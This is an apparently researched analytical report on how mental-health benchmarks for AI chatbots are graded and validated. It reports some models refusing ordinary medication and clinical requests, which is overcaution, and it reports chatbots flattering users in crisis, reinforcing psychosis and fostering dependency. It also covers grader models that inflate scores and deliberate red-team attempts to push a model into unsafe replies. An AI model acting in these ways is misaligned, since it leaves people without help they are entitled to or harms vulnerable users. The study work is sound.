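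Clinicians disagree even on simpler questions. To build *HealthBench-Psych*, a physician, a clinical social worker and a counsellor independently judged whether conversations were about mental health at all. Their agreement in the first round, corrected for chance, was 0.79 out of a maximum of 1. It fell to 0.49 in the second, smaller round, mainly because one of them was more willing to include doubtful cases; agreement between the other two was 0.84. The team settled each case by majority vote and published the individual votes, so other researchers can see which decisions were close.

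Majority voting works well when one person is more lenient than the rest. It works less well when therapists from different schools of therapy disagree, because the result depends on how many from each school joined the panel. Averaging the weights can be worse. If two clinicians give a behaviour +8 and a third considers it harmful and gives it −7, the average is +3, which matches none of their opinions.

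Another option is to keep only the criteria that everyone accepts, but that changes what the test measures. Clinicians are most likely to agree on items like giving a crisis line number or avoiding insults, so a rubric made only of those would resemble the broad criteria that OpenAI wanted to replace. Having a single clinician approve each rubric keeps the detail, but the criteria would then reflect that clinician's preferences.

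Disputes about helpfulness can even change which reply counts as safer. In the example of the father and daughter, suppose a clinician objects to the +5 criterion because parents should find their own words, and the panel removes it. The positive weights now add up to 11. The reply that raises suicide but blames the father scores 5/11, or 0.45, and the reply that overlooks the danger falls to 3/11, or 0.27. Removing the criterion has reversed the order of the two replies, even though the panel's views on suicide risk haven't changed.

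## How far an automated grader agrees with clinicians

The weights in a rubric only work if the grader correctly judges which criteria are met, because the score is calculated as if every judgment were correct. If MentalHealthBench has 5,262 criteria, as DoNews reported, testing one model requires at least 5,262 judgments. A grader with 94% accuracy would get about 316 of them wrong. If those errors were randomly distributed, they would affect nearly a quarter of the conversations.

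To find out how often a grader is right, researchers give clinicians a sample of the conversations, model replies and criteria it read. The clinicians judge these without seeing the grader's verdicts, since people tend to go along with an answer they have already seen. Bentley (2026) compared automated and clinician ratings for VERA-MH, the suicide risk test. Several clinicians should judge each item, because with only one, researchers can't separate the grader's errors from that clinician's quirks.

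Checking answers takes clinicians a lot of time. In the CounselChat study, *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), the typical professional spent 82 minutes on 20 answers. At that pace, three clinicians would need about 250 hours between them to check one model's replies to 1,215 conversations. Researchers therefore check a sample and assume that the automated grader does equally well on the rest.

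For HealthBench, OpenAI compared its grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians. The Decoder reported that the grader agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other. This standard is sensible because no grader can match every clinician when clinicians disagree, but it is low for questions on which they disagree a lot.

### What the agreement figures measure

The simplest figure is the percentage of verdicts on which the grader and the clinicians agree. It can look good even when the grader misses much of what matters. In this invented example, clinicians and a grader check 100 replies for one serious fault:

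| | Clinicians found the fault | Clinicians found no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Grader found the fault | 5 | 1 |
| Grader found no fault | 5 | 89 |

The grader and the clinicians agree on 94 of the 100 replies, but the grader misses half of the replies that the clinicians found faulty. A grader that never found a fault would still agree with the clinicians on 90.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

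kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here the clinicians found the fault in 10% of replies and the grader in 6%. If they had picked those replies at random, both would have found a fault 0.6% of the time and neither would have 84.6% of the time, so chance agreement is 85.2%. Observed agreement is 94%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.852) ÷ (1 − 0.852), or 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

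F1 leaves out the 89 easy cases. It combines precision, the share of the faults the grader reported that were real (5 of 6), with recall, the share of real faults that it found (5 of 10). The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.63. Researchers often calculate F1 separately for "met" and "not met" and average the two, so that a grader can't score well by always giving the more common verdict.

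A comparison with ImpactBench shows why the correction for chance matters. ImpactBench covers AI's effects on people, including their learning, relationships and finances as well as their mental health. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had experts review a sample of its automated judge's verdicts, and a majority of the experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667. Those two numbers imply that chance agreement was about 50%, so the verdicts were probably split fairly evenly. The invented grader's raw agreement is more than ten points higher than that of ImpactBench's judge, but its kappa is lower.

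An error rate of one in six still distorts the scores. If the errors are random, they pull every model's score towards 50%. A model that shows a behaviour 90% of the time would appear to show it 77% of the time, and a model that shows it 60% of the time would appear to show it 57% of the time. The models would stay in the same order, but the gap between them would shrink from 30 points to 20.

### Where K-Bench's judge makes its mistakes

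The most detailed figures come from *K-Bench*, the benchmark of high-risk conversations. Six clinicians, some still in training, rated 151 transcripts. They came from clinical psychology, counselling psychology and systemic psychotherapy, which treats people in the context of their relationships. At least three clinicians rated each transcript, and the team took the most common answer to each item as the consensus. Two researchers settled ties and discrepancies by going back to the transcript. The team then compared the consensus with ratings from a fixed version of GPT-4o.

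| Part of the rubric | Clinicians agreeing with each other | Judge agreeing with the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| How severe the user's risk is | 75.3% | 82.5% |
| Identifying the risk | 84.5% | 86.5% |
| Clinical judgement | 98.2% | 100% |
| Exploring the risk | 82.1% | 87.0% |
| Five broader qualities, such as ethics and support | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Headline figure (the last three rows combined) | 89.4% | 94.2% |

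*K-Bench* concludes that the judge applied the clinicians' standard more consistently than the clinicians did among themselves. The judge's agreement was higher, but the comparison favors it because the judge was compared with a consensus, which had already filtered out most individual mistakes. When two clinicians are compared, mistakes by either one can lower their agreement.

Suppose each item has two possible answers and each clinician independently picks the right one 94.4% of the time. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.944² + 0.056² = 89.4% of the time, the same as the table's figure for pairs of clinicians. But each clinician would match a correct consensus more often, 94.4% of the time, which is almost the same as the judge's 94.2%. Real items are messier than this, but the judge was probably about as good as one typical clinician, which is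 impressive for something so cheap to run.

The headline figure also leaves out the two parts of the rubric where the judge did worst, which cover how severe the risk is and what it consists of. For the items it includes, the percentages imply that the judge disagreed with the consensus about 390 times. About 363 of those disagreements were over exploring the risk, that is, whether the model tries to find out what it needs to know about the danger the person is in.

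The judge is least reliable on exploring the risk, which is also where models differ most. Across the 125 model configurations on *K-Bench*'s leaderboard, which vary in settings as well as in the underlying model, scores for exploring the risk ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. The judge's perfect record on clinical judgement means less than it seems to, because the average score there was 99.8, and a judge that passed every reply would be right almost every time.

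A grader that errs on 13% of items is still accurate enough to distinguish a model scoring 30 from one scoring 90, but not to rank the models at the top, where the leading overall scores were 0.01 points apart.

The team used the same 151 transcripts to calibrate the judge and to validate it. If they adjusted its instructions to fix its mistakes on those transcripts, it may do somewhat worse on new ones. Testing it on transcripts that nobody had looked at while writing the instructions would give a more trustworthy figure.

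The clinician consensus used to test the judge is weakest on suicide risk. Pairs of clinicians agreed on its severity only 65.7% of the time, and the judge matched the consensus 77.5% of the time. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) also reports that experts rarely agree on which replies are safe, and Stanford University (2026) adds that averaging their ratings does not produce reliable safety evaluations in high-risk cases. The Stanford researchers want developers to use this disagreement when training models and protecting users.

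A validation study that compares a grader with the majority view of clinicians could hide disagreement among them. If two clinicians consider a reply safe and the third considers it dangerous, a grader that passes it counts as correct, and the results omit the third clinician's reason. Reporting agreement separately for unanimous and disputed replies would show whether the grader fails where clinicians agree, which is a fault in the grader, or only where they disagree.

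### Judges that rate too generously

Random grading errors mostly make a ranking less precise, but overly generous grades are worse in this field because they make unsafe replies look safe. *CounselBench* found that model judges systematically overrated the answers and overlooked safety concerns that the experts had raised.

Li and colleagues collected four answers to each of the 100 questions, from GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a therapist on the forum. Five professionals rated each answer without knowing who had written it, producing 2,000 evaluations. They scored overall quality, empathy, specificity, factual consistency and toxicity on scales, and answered yes or no to whether the reply gave medical advice that only a licensed professional should give. They also had to copy out the passages that had influenced them and explain several of their ratings. Nine AI models then rated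 the same answers with the same rubric.

A generous judge that mostly rewarded warmth and detail would correctly pick Llama 3.3 as the best model but miss the experts' main complaint about it. The experts rated Llama's answers the most empathetic and specific, and gave them an average of 4.29 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.28 for GPT-4. But they also flagged 14% of Llama's answers for unauthorised medical advice, twice GPT-4's rate.

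Judges and experts may disagree partly because they have different ideas of what is safe. Some of the flagged advice recommended therapy techniques. A licensed counsellor may think that nobody should suggest a technique without first assessing the person, whereas a model may rate it as a practical suggestion for someone who asked for help. MentalHealthBench is also meant to measure helpfulness, so its experts might even award points for some of the advice that these professionals flagged. A grader can apply the right standard only if the criterion states it.

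In a larger study, Badawi and colleagues also found that model judges systematically inflated their scores. They compared four judges with human experts over 70,000 ratings of replies to real counselling conversations. The judges were reliable on qualities such as guidance and informativeness, less precise on empathy, and partly unreliable on safety and relevance.

The team measured this agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which shows how closely two sets of ratings match. Different versions of the ICC can give different results for the same ratings. If experts rate three replies 2, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 3, 4 and 5, the version that measures consistency gives a perfect 1, because the judge's ratings have the same order and gaps as the experts'. The version that measures absolute agreement gives 0.67, because each of the judge's ratings is one point too high.

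A constant bonus like this doesn't change which model ranks higher, but it seriously distorts a company's claim that 95% of its model's replies are safe. Safety claims are usually about absolute rates, so a validation study that only checks rankings isn't enough to support them.

*MINDEVAL* (Sword Health, 2025) checked whether its automated judge ranked therapy sessions as psychologists did. The main statistic was Kendall's tau, which is the share of session pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. If psychologists rank three sessions A, B, C and the judge ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two of the three pairs, and tau is 2/3 − 1/3, or 0.33. Sword Health reported moderate to high correlations, well within the range of agreement among the human experts. This supports using the judge to compare models. All 12 tested models averaged below 4 out of 6, but the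 correlations are little evidence of whether those scores are too harsh or too kind.

### Whether yes-or-no criteria are easier to grade

A grader should apply a specific yes-or-no criterion more reliably than it rates empathy out of 5, because the criterion needs less interpretation and a fluent style is less likely to influence the verdict.

The evidence only partly supports this. In *K-Bench*, clinicians and the judge both had the most trouble rating severity, which used an ordered scale. On supportive conversation, a quality close to empathy, the judge agreed with the consensus on every item, and the clinicians agreed with each other on 93.1% of items. Splitting a broad quality into separate items may therefore help a lot, but most models also scored very highly on this part, which makes agreement easier.

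The judges that scored generously in *CounselBench* mostly used scales, as did the therapy judge in *MINDEVAL*. In *K-Bench*, the results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, suggest that a judge doesn't need to be especially new to follow a detailed rubric. People suing OpenAI called the same model "dangerously sycophantic", so a model can apparently be too agreeable in its own conversations and still detect, when given a rubric, that another model didn't ask an important question.

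But the yes-or-no question in *CounselBench*, whether an answer contained unauthorised medical advice, was one of the hardest for the experts. Some were unsure how to answer it in pilot studies, so Li and colleagues added the option "I am not sure". They did the same for factual consistency, which used a four-point scale, but not for empathy or specificity. The experts apparently found it easier to rate empathy out of 5 than to decide whether an answer gave medical advice.

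ImpactBench also defines specific behaviours for its judge to look for, yet the experts disagreed with one in six of the judge's verdicts. A vague criterion still requires judgement, even with fewer possible answers.

Percentage agreement can also exaggerate the advantage of yes-or-no criteria. Two people answering at random agree half the time when there are two equally likely answers, but only a fifth of the time with five. Agreement of 80% is therefore much less impressive on a yes-or-no question than on a five-point scale, and researchers should compare the two formats using a measure such as kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The fairest test would have the same clinicians and the same grader assess the same replies in both formats. Comparing separate studies is less reliable because they also differ in their conversations, experts and judges.

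Even specific criteria have borderline cases. In the earlier example of the father and his daughter, one criterion gave 8 points to a reply that told him to ask her directly whether she was thinking about suicide. Suppose a model writes, "Ask her gently what she meant last night, and don't be afraid to name what worries you." One clinician might mark the criterion as met because this is as much as a frightened father can manage. Another might mark it as not met because the word "suicide" is missing. On a scale, both could give partial credit, but with a yes-or-no criterion, their small disagreement changes the score by 8 points.

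Better wording can fix some of this. The writer could state whether an indirect question counts, or split the criterion in two, with some points for encouraging the father to ask about the remark and the rest for naming suicide. Validation data can also help show which criteria to rewrite. If clinicians keep disagreeing about one, the problem is probably the criterion rather than the grader.

### Whether graders favour their own developer's models

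OpenAI made MentalHealthBench and uses it to test its own models, so it is reasonable to ask whether the grading favours them. HealthDay's *OpenAI Releases HealthBench Dataset to Test AI in Health Care* reported that some experts objected in 2025 to OpenAI grading its own models on HealthBench. Girish Nadkarni, who leads work on AI and human health at Mount Sinai in New York, warned that automated grading "may hide errors shared by both model and grader".

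Favouritism and shared errors are different problems. A grader might give higher scores to replies that resemble its own in tone, length and order of ideas, which would give its developer's models an unfair advantage. Shared errors can occur without favouritism. If neither the model nor the grader recognises that "she's been giving her things away" can be a warning sign, the grader may not penalise the model for missing it. A model from another company that missed the same sign would benefit just as much.

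Specific criteria, such as whether a reply asks about the daughter's safety, should limit favouritism because they require little judgement. Criteria about tone or excessive length leave more room for it, since a grader may not penalise habits it shares.

The best check is to compare the grader with clinicians separately for each developer's models. Suppose clinicians pass 70% of the replies from the grader's own developer and 72% of a rival's, while the grader passes 78% and 75%. The grader's pass rate is 8 points too high for its own developer and 3 points too high for the rival, and this 5-point difference reverses their order. An overall agreement figure would not show this. Detecting the difference takes a fairly large sample. With 500 verdicts for each developer and a grader that disagrees with clinicians on one verdict in ten, its margin of error would be about ±4 points.

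Leaderboards provide weaker evidence about whether a judge favors its own developer's models. *K-Bench*'s judge is an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, while GPT-5.2 led on suicide and self-harm. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined score for handling risk and led on domestic violence, so an overwhelming preference for OpenAI's models is unlikely. A small preference is still possible, and it would be enough to decide first place when the leaders are 0.01 points apart.

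Researchers can also replace the grader. *HealthBench-Psych* used judges from three vendors to grade the same 20 models. If a model does well only when its own developer's judge grades it, that is a strong sign of favouritism. Because MentalHealthBench is open, outside researchers can run the same kind of check on it without OpenAI's help.

Using several vendors' judges is much less effective against shared errors, because models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. Three judges may all give a high score to a warm, well-organised reply that overlooks the danger, and their agreement would then be falsely reassuring. Clinicians still have to read some of the replies, and it makes sense to include plenty that every judge passed.

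## How models scored and what users said

OpenAI's announcement of MentalHealthBench has one section on how models performed and another on users' perspectives on mental health. The system cards OpenAI published in October 2026 also cover the benchmark.

Comparing these scores with anyone else's requires knowing which settings OpenAI used, because the same model could score differently at different reasoning settings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, says that the company runs its safety tests, including those on mental health, at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because most people use ChatGPT that way. It runs capability tests at the highest setting. Either choice would be defensible for MentalHealthBench, which measures both safety and helpfulness.

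The same model name can refer to more than one version. In August 2026, different OpenAI products used different versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, one from July and one from August. OpenAI also warned that scores on its tests of challenging prompts are generally not comparable between system cards, because it keeps changing the policies, graders and conversations.

### An outside comparison of 20 models

*HealthBench-Psych* is probably the closest independent comparison. A team at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston built it from HealthBench in August 2026, without external funding. It uses the same kind of weighted criteria as MentalHealthBench and covers models from eight developers, but its conversations and rubrics are different, so the two benchmarks' scores are not interchangeable.

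To find the mental health conversations, the team had an AI model screen all 5,000 conversations in HealthBench. Three clinicians then reviewed the 641 that looked relevant or doubtful, mixed with 150 that the model had rejected, without knowing which ones it had rejected. They wanted to keep nine of the 150, or 6%. This was above the team's limit of 5%, so the team searched the rejected conversations again and recovered 14 more. In a second check, the clinicians wanted to keep only one of 25, or 4%, and the team stopped searching.

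One in 25 is a weak basis for stopping, because the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 20%. The team estimates that roughly 6% of the rejected conversations, or about 250, have some mental health content by a generous standard, so the final 610 are a conservative selection.

The largest group of conversations, with 112, is about mental health during pregnancy and after birth. Another 84 are about anxiety, 69 about psychiatric medication and 57 about mood disorders. Only 19 are mainly about suicide or self-harm. Some users are clinicians who want help with a patient's notes.

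Each model wrote one reply to each conversation, with no extra instructions. GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then graded every reply separately, and the team averaged their scores. To check its set-up, the team repeated OpenAI's test of GPT-4.1 on HealthBench's 1,000 hardest conversations. GPT-4.1 scored 15.7 out of 100, compared with OpenAI's published score of 16.

| Model | Developer | All 610 conversations | 119 hard conversations |
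|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 62.7 | 40.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 62.4 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 62.0 | 41.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 61.2 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 61.0 | 40.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 59.1 | 35.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 57.8 | 31.8 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 56.8 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 55.4 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | Qwen | 55.2 | 27.4 |
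| Mistral Large | Mistral | 54.4 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 53.8 | 28.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 53.3 | 29.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 52.7 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 51.2 | 22.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 45.7 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen | 44.6 | 17.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 44.1 | 18.1 |
| Mistral Small | Mistral | about 36 | 8.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI | 17.6 | 0.0 |

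Scores are out of 100. Even Kimi K2.6 missed more than a third of the available points. A good reply can still leave out several things that a physician thought worth a few points, so this doesn't mean a third of its replies were bad.

The mental health scores are close to the scores for health in general. With GPT-4.1 as the only judge, as in OpenAI's original test, GPT-4.1 scored 48.3 on the mental health conversations and 48 on HealthBench as a whole, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.9 and 52. The averages don't show whether models are about equally good at both or whether the rubrics mostly reward something general, such as thoroughness. In the second case, scoring the mental health conversations separately adds little.

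### The tie at the top

The top five models scored within 1.7 points of each other, and each score has a 95% margin of error of about two points. *HealthBench-Psych* calls them statistically tied.

One model can be reliably better than another even when their margins overlap. All the models answered the same conversations, so researchers can subtract one model's score from another's in each conversation and average the differences. This removes much of the noise caused by some conversations being harder than others. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 have overlapping margins, but Opus 5 scored 2.9 points higher on average, with a range of 1.3 to 4.5, so it was almost certainly better on this test.

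Of the ten possible pairs among the first five models, two showed differences just large enough to be statistically significant: GPT-5.6 Sol trailed Kimi K2.6 by 1.7 points and GPT-5.5 by 1.4. With ten comparisons, at least one false difference would appear about 40% of the time if all the models were equally good and the comparisons were independent. After the team corrected for this, neither difference remained significant.

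The leading models also remain statistically tied on the 119 conversations that appear on OpenAI's published list of hard HealthBench conversations. The leaders score more than 20 points lower on these, and Claude Opus 5 moves into first place, but the margins of error for all ten differences between the leaders include zero. Scores are more spread out on the harder set, where GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GPT-4.1 grows from about 10 points to 19. But the margins of error roughly double because there are only a fifth as many conversations, so the harder set isn't much better for telling models apart.

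Changing the judge makes almost no difference to the models' ranking. Any two of the three judges disagreed about which model was better in only five to seven of the 190 possible pairs of the 20 models. All three ranked Kimi K2.6 first, and none of them comes from its developer. In the raw scores, judges seemed to favour or penalise their own developers' models, in no consistent direction. After the team adjusted for some judges scoring every model more strictly, that effect shrank to within the noise.

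The judges differed a lot in strictness. The average score over all models was 52.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 7.7 points above that, GPT-4.1 graded 3.2 points below it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 4.5 points below it. The same replies could therefore score 12 points higher with one judge than with another, about seven times the gap between first and fifth place. MentalHealthBench scores from different judges can't sensibly go in the same ranking.

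### Replies that never came

Claude Opus 5 refused 10 of the 610 conversations and Claude Fable 5 refused three others, returning nothing each time. No other model refused any. When the team resent the refused conversations, both models refused them again.

Fable 5 refused three requests, all about neurodegenerative disease, including a question about markers for early Alzheimer's. Most of the requests Opus 5 refused were about psychiatric medication or came from clinicians asking about patient care. One came from a psychiatrist who wanted a template for an evaluation note. Another came from someone who had had severe anxiety attacks for about two years, no longer trusted doctors after a misdiagnosis, and wanted to know what to buy at a pharmacy.

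In a third conversation, the user wanted to stop taking an anxiety medicine but could remember only that its name began with C. An assistant had explained earlier that one of the likely candidates can cause serious withdrawal symptoms. The user then said, "I just want a direct answer, no more back-and-forth", and asked whether it was safe to stop right away. Not answering would be a poor response because the user may then stop taking the medicine anyway.

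The team graded the empty replies like any others, and they scored close to zero or below. Without its ten refusals, Opus 5 would have scored 63.1 instead of 62.0 and ranked first, ahead of Kimi K2.6 at 62.7.

These results come from the API, the developers' interface, and the team doesn't take a position on when a model should refuse. None of these requests looks like one where saying nothing would protect the user, though a refusal can be right in other cases.

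### Whether newer models do better

Over several years the improvement is large. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 17.6, GPT-4.1 scored 51.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 62.4.

The most recent steps look different. According to *HealthBench-Psych*, the newest leading model from each of three developers did worse than the one before it:

| Newer model | Older model | Difference in points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Kimi K2.6 | −5.9 | −7.7 to −4.1 |
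| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | −2.9 | −4.5 to −1.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | −1.4 | −2.6 to −0.2 |

The first two declines are clear, and the third is marginal. All three developers' newer models had improved on general benchmarks, so the team concludes that improving a model's general ability doesn't automatically improve its conversations about mental health. Three pairs of models is a small sample for such a broad conclusion. The models also ran at their default settings, so they may have used different amounts of computing on each reply.

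OpenAI's own figures show the opposite for its models. On the full HealthBench, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.0, compared with 51.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT. These results don't strictly contradict each other. OpenAI compared the versions that ChatGPT users get, and its test covered all of health. It also adjusted the scores for the length of the replies, which widened the gap between the two models from 1.2 points to 3.6.

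The same system card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the latest GPT-5.5 Instant on self-harm when simulated users put the models under pressure in long conversations. The two models did about the same on mental health and emotional reliance. But when OpenAI tried the new model in ChatGPT, it saw no increase in undesirable replies in any of the three areas. The company said it would keep monitoring and look into why the results differed. One plausible reason is that OpenAI built the test from difficult cases, which may be too rare in normal use for a decline to show up.

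Transluce found that newer models have improved significantly with users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggle with less clear-cut cases. So a newer model can handle emergencies better than an older one but do no better, or slightly worse, in the conversations that make up most of a general benchmark.

### What a few points can mean

Longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI ran several models at different verbosity settings to estimate how much length raises scores. On HealthBench, each additional 500 characters, or roughly 80 words, added 2.99 points. OpenAI now subtracts 2.99 points for each 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter replies.

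At that rate, the whole 1.7-point spread among *HealthBench-Psych*'s top five models equals the gain from about 45 more words per reply. *HealthBench-Psych* uses HealthBench's original scoring rule, which doesn't adjust for length. The rate comes from OpenAI's models on general health questions, so it may differ for other developers' models. It also varies between tests. An extra 500 characters added only 0.20 points on the 34 shared criteria that physicians checked most thoroughly but 3.92 points on the hard conversations, so MentalHealthBench would need its own estimate.

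The same difference in score can also have different causes. Claude Opus 5 lost 1.1 points by giving ten people no answer. A model could lose the same amount by writing about 30 fewer words in every reply, which most users would barely notice and might even prefer, whereas the ten people would certainly notice getting no answer. Telling these cases apart requires looking at how the scores are distributed, or at least reading the worst replies.

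Adding conversations reduces random error but not the effects of length, strictness or refusals. If DoNews's count of MentalHealthBench conversations is right and the benchmark's scores vary about as much as those in *HealthBench-Psych*, a model's overall score would have a margin of error of about ±1.5 points. The margin would probably be somewhat larger because MentalHealthBench's rubrics are shorter.

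The same arithmetic gives a margin of about ±12 points for the 19 conversations about suicide and self-harm in *HealthBench-Psych*. That margin is too wide for the benchmark's ranking to reliably show which of the leading models is safest for a suicidal person.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that model rankings in ImpactBench changed with the simulated user's age, so the best model for adults may not be the best for teenagers. In August 2026, OpenAI began publishing separate tests for users under 18, based on some of the hardest examples from real use. It found no statistically significant difference between GPT-5.6 and the GPT-5.5 versions it tested. This doesn't show that the models are equally safe, because a small test can easily miss a real difference.

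A gap of ten points or more, like the one between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-4.1, is larger than chance could plausibly produce, and replies would have to be about 270 words longer for length alone to account for it. A gap of two or three points between leading models is a reason to look at their replies, but not much of a basis for choosing between them.

### When users and experts disagree

Experts supplied MentalHealthBench's criteria, so it makes sense for OpenAI to consider users' perspectives as well. Clinicians have seen how similar situations turned out for other people, but users know what they have already tried, what they can afford and whether a reply made them feel stupid.

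Users and clinicians can prefer different replies, as in the case of the person who wanted to stop taking an unidentified medicine. That user would probably have liked a plain "yes", which could have been dangerous. A clinician might give full marks to a careful page on withdrawal, which the user had already said they didn't want to read. A better reply would say no, explain in one sentence that some of these medicines are dangerous to stop suddenly, and suggest asking a pharmacist today which one it is. That reply would please the clinician, and the user might act on it.

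When users like a reply that experts mark down, researchers should first check whether the users could have seen the problem. For example, a man might paste in a message from his ex-girlfriend and ask whether she wants him back. If the model replied "yes, she clearly misses you", an expert would take points off, because nobody can tell that from one message. The man would rate the reply highly straight away, but his rating a week later could be very different. Studies that collect ratings only at the end of a conversation will therefore tend to overrate flattery.

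Developers can train models on users' approval, but doing so without a check from experts would push a model towards agreeing with people. The states suing OpenAI say roughly this happened with ChatGPT. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in a quarter of conversations about relationships, which suggests that this tendency is strongest where people most want to hear that they are right.

The experts are sometimes wrong. For example, a panel might reward three extra paragraphs of caution that nobody reads. OpenAI acknowledges that unnecessarily long replies can score higher even though they can be less useful to both users and clinicians. In that case, users and experts agree, and the problem is with the scoring.

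Disagreements about independence are harder to settle. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that the models in ImpactBench were generally good at emotional support but poor at helping people learn and do things for themselves. On learning and skills, models showed the desirable behaviours in 45.9% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable ones in only 16.3%. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a difficult message to their sister will probably be happy to get one, but an expert might prefer a reply that helps them find their own words. The user probably has a point if they want help with one message on a bad evening, but the expert does if the user asks for help with every such message for a year.

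If experts like a reply and users don't, the harm is easier to miss. People who feel lectured may close the chat, or learn to leave out whatever triggered the warning. The model would then be unable to help with that problem, however good its advice. Fixed test conversations can't measure this effect because the user in them never leaves the chat.

Developers should probably report the two views separately, because a single score would hide the conflict between them, and let each group decide what it knows best. Users' ratings are good evidence about tone, length and whether advice is practical, and developers should use them to revise the criteria on those points. The ratings are poor evidence about danger, especially when they come from people who are manic or losing touch with reality, who may like a reply because it agrees with them.

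A survey of people who currently use a chatbot leaves out those who stopped because it didn't help, and people in the worst distress are less likely to fill in a survey. The answers will therefore come mainly from people with everyday problems who are already fairly satisfied. Their preferences are a reasonable guide for non-acute conversations, but a much weaker guide to what someone in an emergency needs.

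## Tests that simulate long conversations and crises

*HealthBench-Psych* asked each model for a single reply to an existing conversation. In the other main type of test, an AI model plays the user and answers the tested model turn by turn, and a judge then scores the whole conversation.

Researchers first write a persona. In an invented example, Marcus is 34, has slept three hours a night for a week and believes that a radio presenter is sending him instructions. He first asks for help with a business plan and mentions the radio only after the chatbot has praised the plan. The researchers give this description to an AI model, the simulated user, which writes Marcus's first message. The tested model sees only Marcus's messages, not the description. It replies, and the two models continue the conversation for a set number of turns. A third model, the judge, then reads the transcript and marks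 which behaviours occurred, such as encouraging the delusion or suggesting that Marcus talk to someone he trusts.

The researchers then run the Marcus simulation several more times with each model they compare, because both sides word their messages differently each time and one unlucky early reply can change the course of the conversation.

Testing with real users would be more realistic, but it would put someone in Marcus's state at risk. It is also slow and expensive, according to *DIAL* (2025), a paper on making simulated users more lifelike.

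### What a single prompt misses

Most current models would probably respond well if a fixed prompt contained a plain statement of Marcus's belief and a question about what he should do. In the simulation, the model has already called his plan brilliant twice, so doubting him now means contradicting its earlier replies. The belief also appears late, in the middle of a paragraph about funding, in a conversation that has looked like a business task from the start.

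Small risks also add up over a long conversation. If a model goes along with a delusion in 2% of its replies, a test with one prompt would usually miss the problem. But the chance of at least one such reply is 33% over 20 replies (1 − 0.98²⁰) and 55% over 40. If each such reply makes the next one more likely, the conversation also gets worse after the first.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) presents SIM-VAIL, an audit that paired nine consumer chatbot models with 30 simulated users, each with a particular psychiatric vulnerability and aim. A judge rated the turns in 810 conversations on 13 kinds of risk. Risk tended to accumulate over several turns instead of appearing suddenly. It occurred with nearly every type of user and in most of the models, although newer models did better. The kind of risk depended on the user's condition.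 This makes sense because repeated reassurance comforts most people but can feed compulsive checking.

*MINDEVAL* found a similar decline in simulated therapy. Sword Health built it because the company could not determine from existing tests whether its own models gave safe and effective care. In *New benchmark shows top LLMs struggle in real mental health care*, a forum post about the results, the developers reported that the models scored below 4 out of 6 on average. Scores were lower when patients had severe symptoms, and lower in conversations of 40 turns than in those of 20. Larger models and those that reason at length were not reliably better.

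The tested models may not be the only cause of the drop in ratings in long conversations. A simulated patient can start repeating itself by turn 35, and a repetitive session will get a poor rating whether the patient or the model caused the repetition. The models also date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how good current models are.

For *DistressBench*, the crisis benchmark from the data company Scale AI, trained testers played the user and tried to lead Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite into unsafe behaviour over about 40 exchanges per conversation. They recorded at least one violation in 18 of 20 conversations. The most common violation, agreeing with or flattering a user in crisis, occurred in 15 conversations. Encouraging emotional dependency and reinforcing psychosis each occurred in ten. The testers were deliberately attacking one small model, and half of the conversations involved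 psychosis, so the 90% violation rate is not an estimate of how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

Establishing when a conversation went wrong is much harder. Scale AI asked three clinicians to rate the safety of 492 individual replies, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was about 0.03, which is almost none. The same clinicians reached 0.64 when they judged final replies against specific criteria. Scale AI withdrew its turn-by-turn results. Better instructions might have improved agreement, but anyone who charts risk rising turn by turn needs evidence that clinicians would draw roughly the same chart.

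Even 40 turns is short compared with some real cases. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words from Allan Brooks's chats with ChatGPT. For nearly a month, ChatGPT had encouraged his delusion that he was saving the world. At 300 words a message, the text Adler analysed would be more than 3,000 messages. The conversations in Transluce's evaluation, the largest of these studies, average about 20.

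### How newer models compare with older ones

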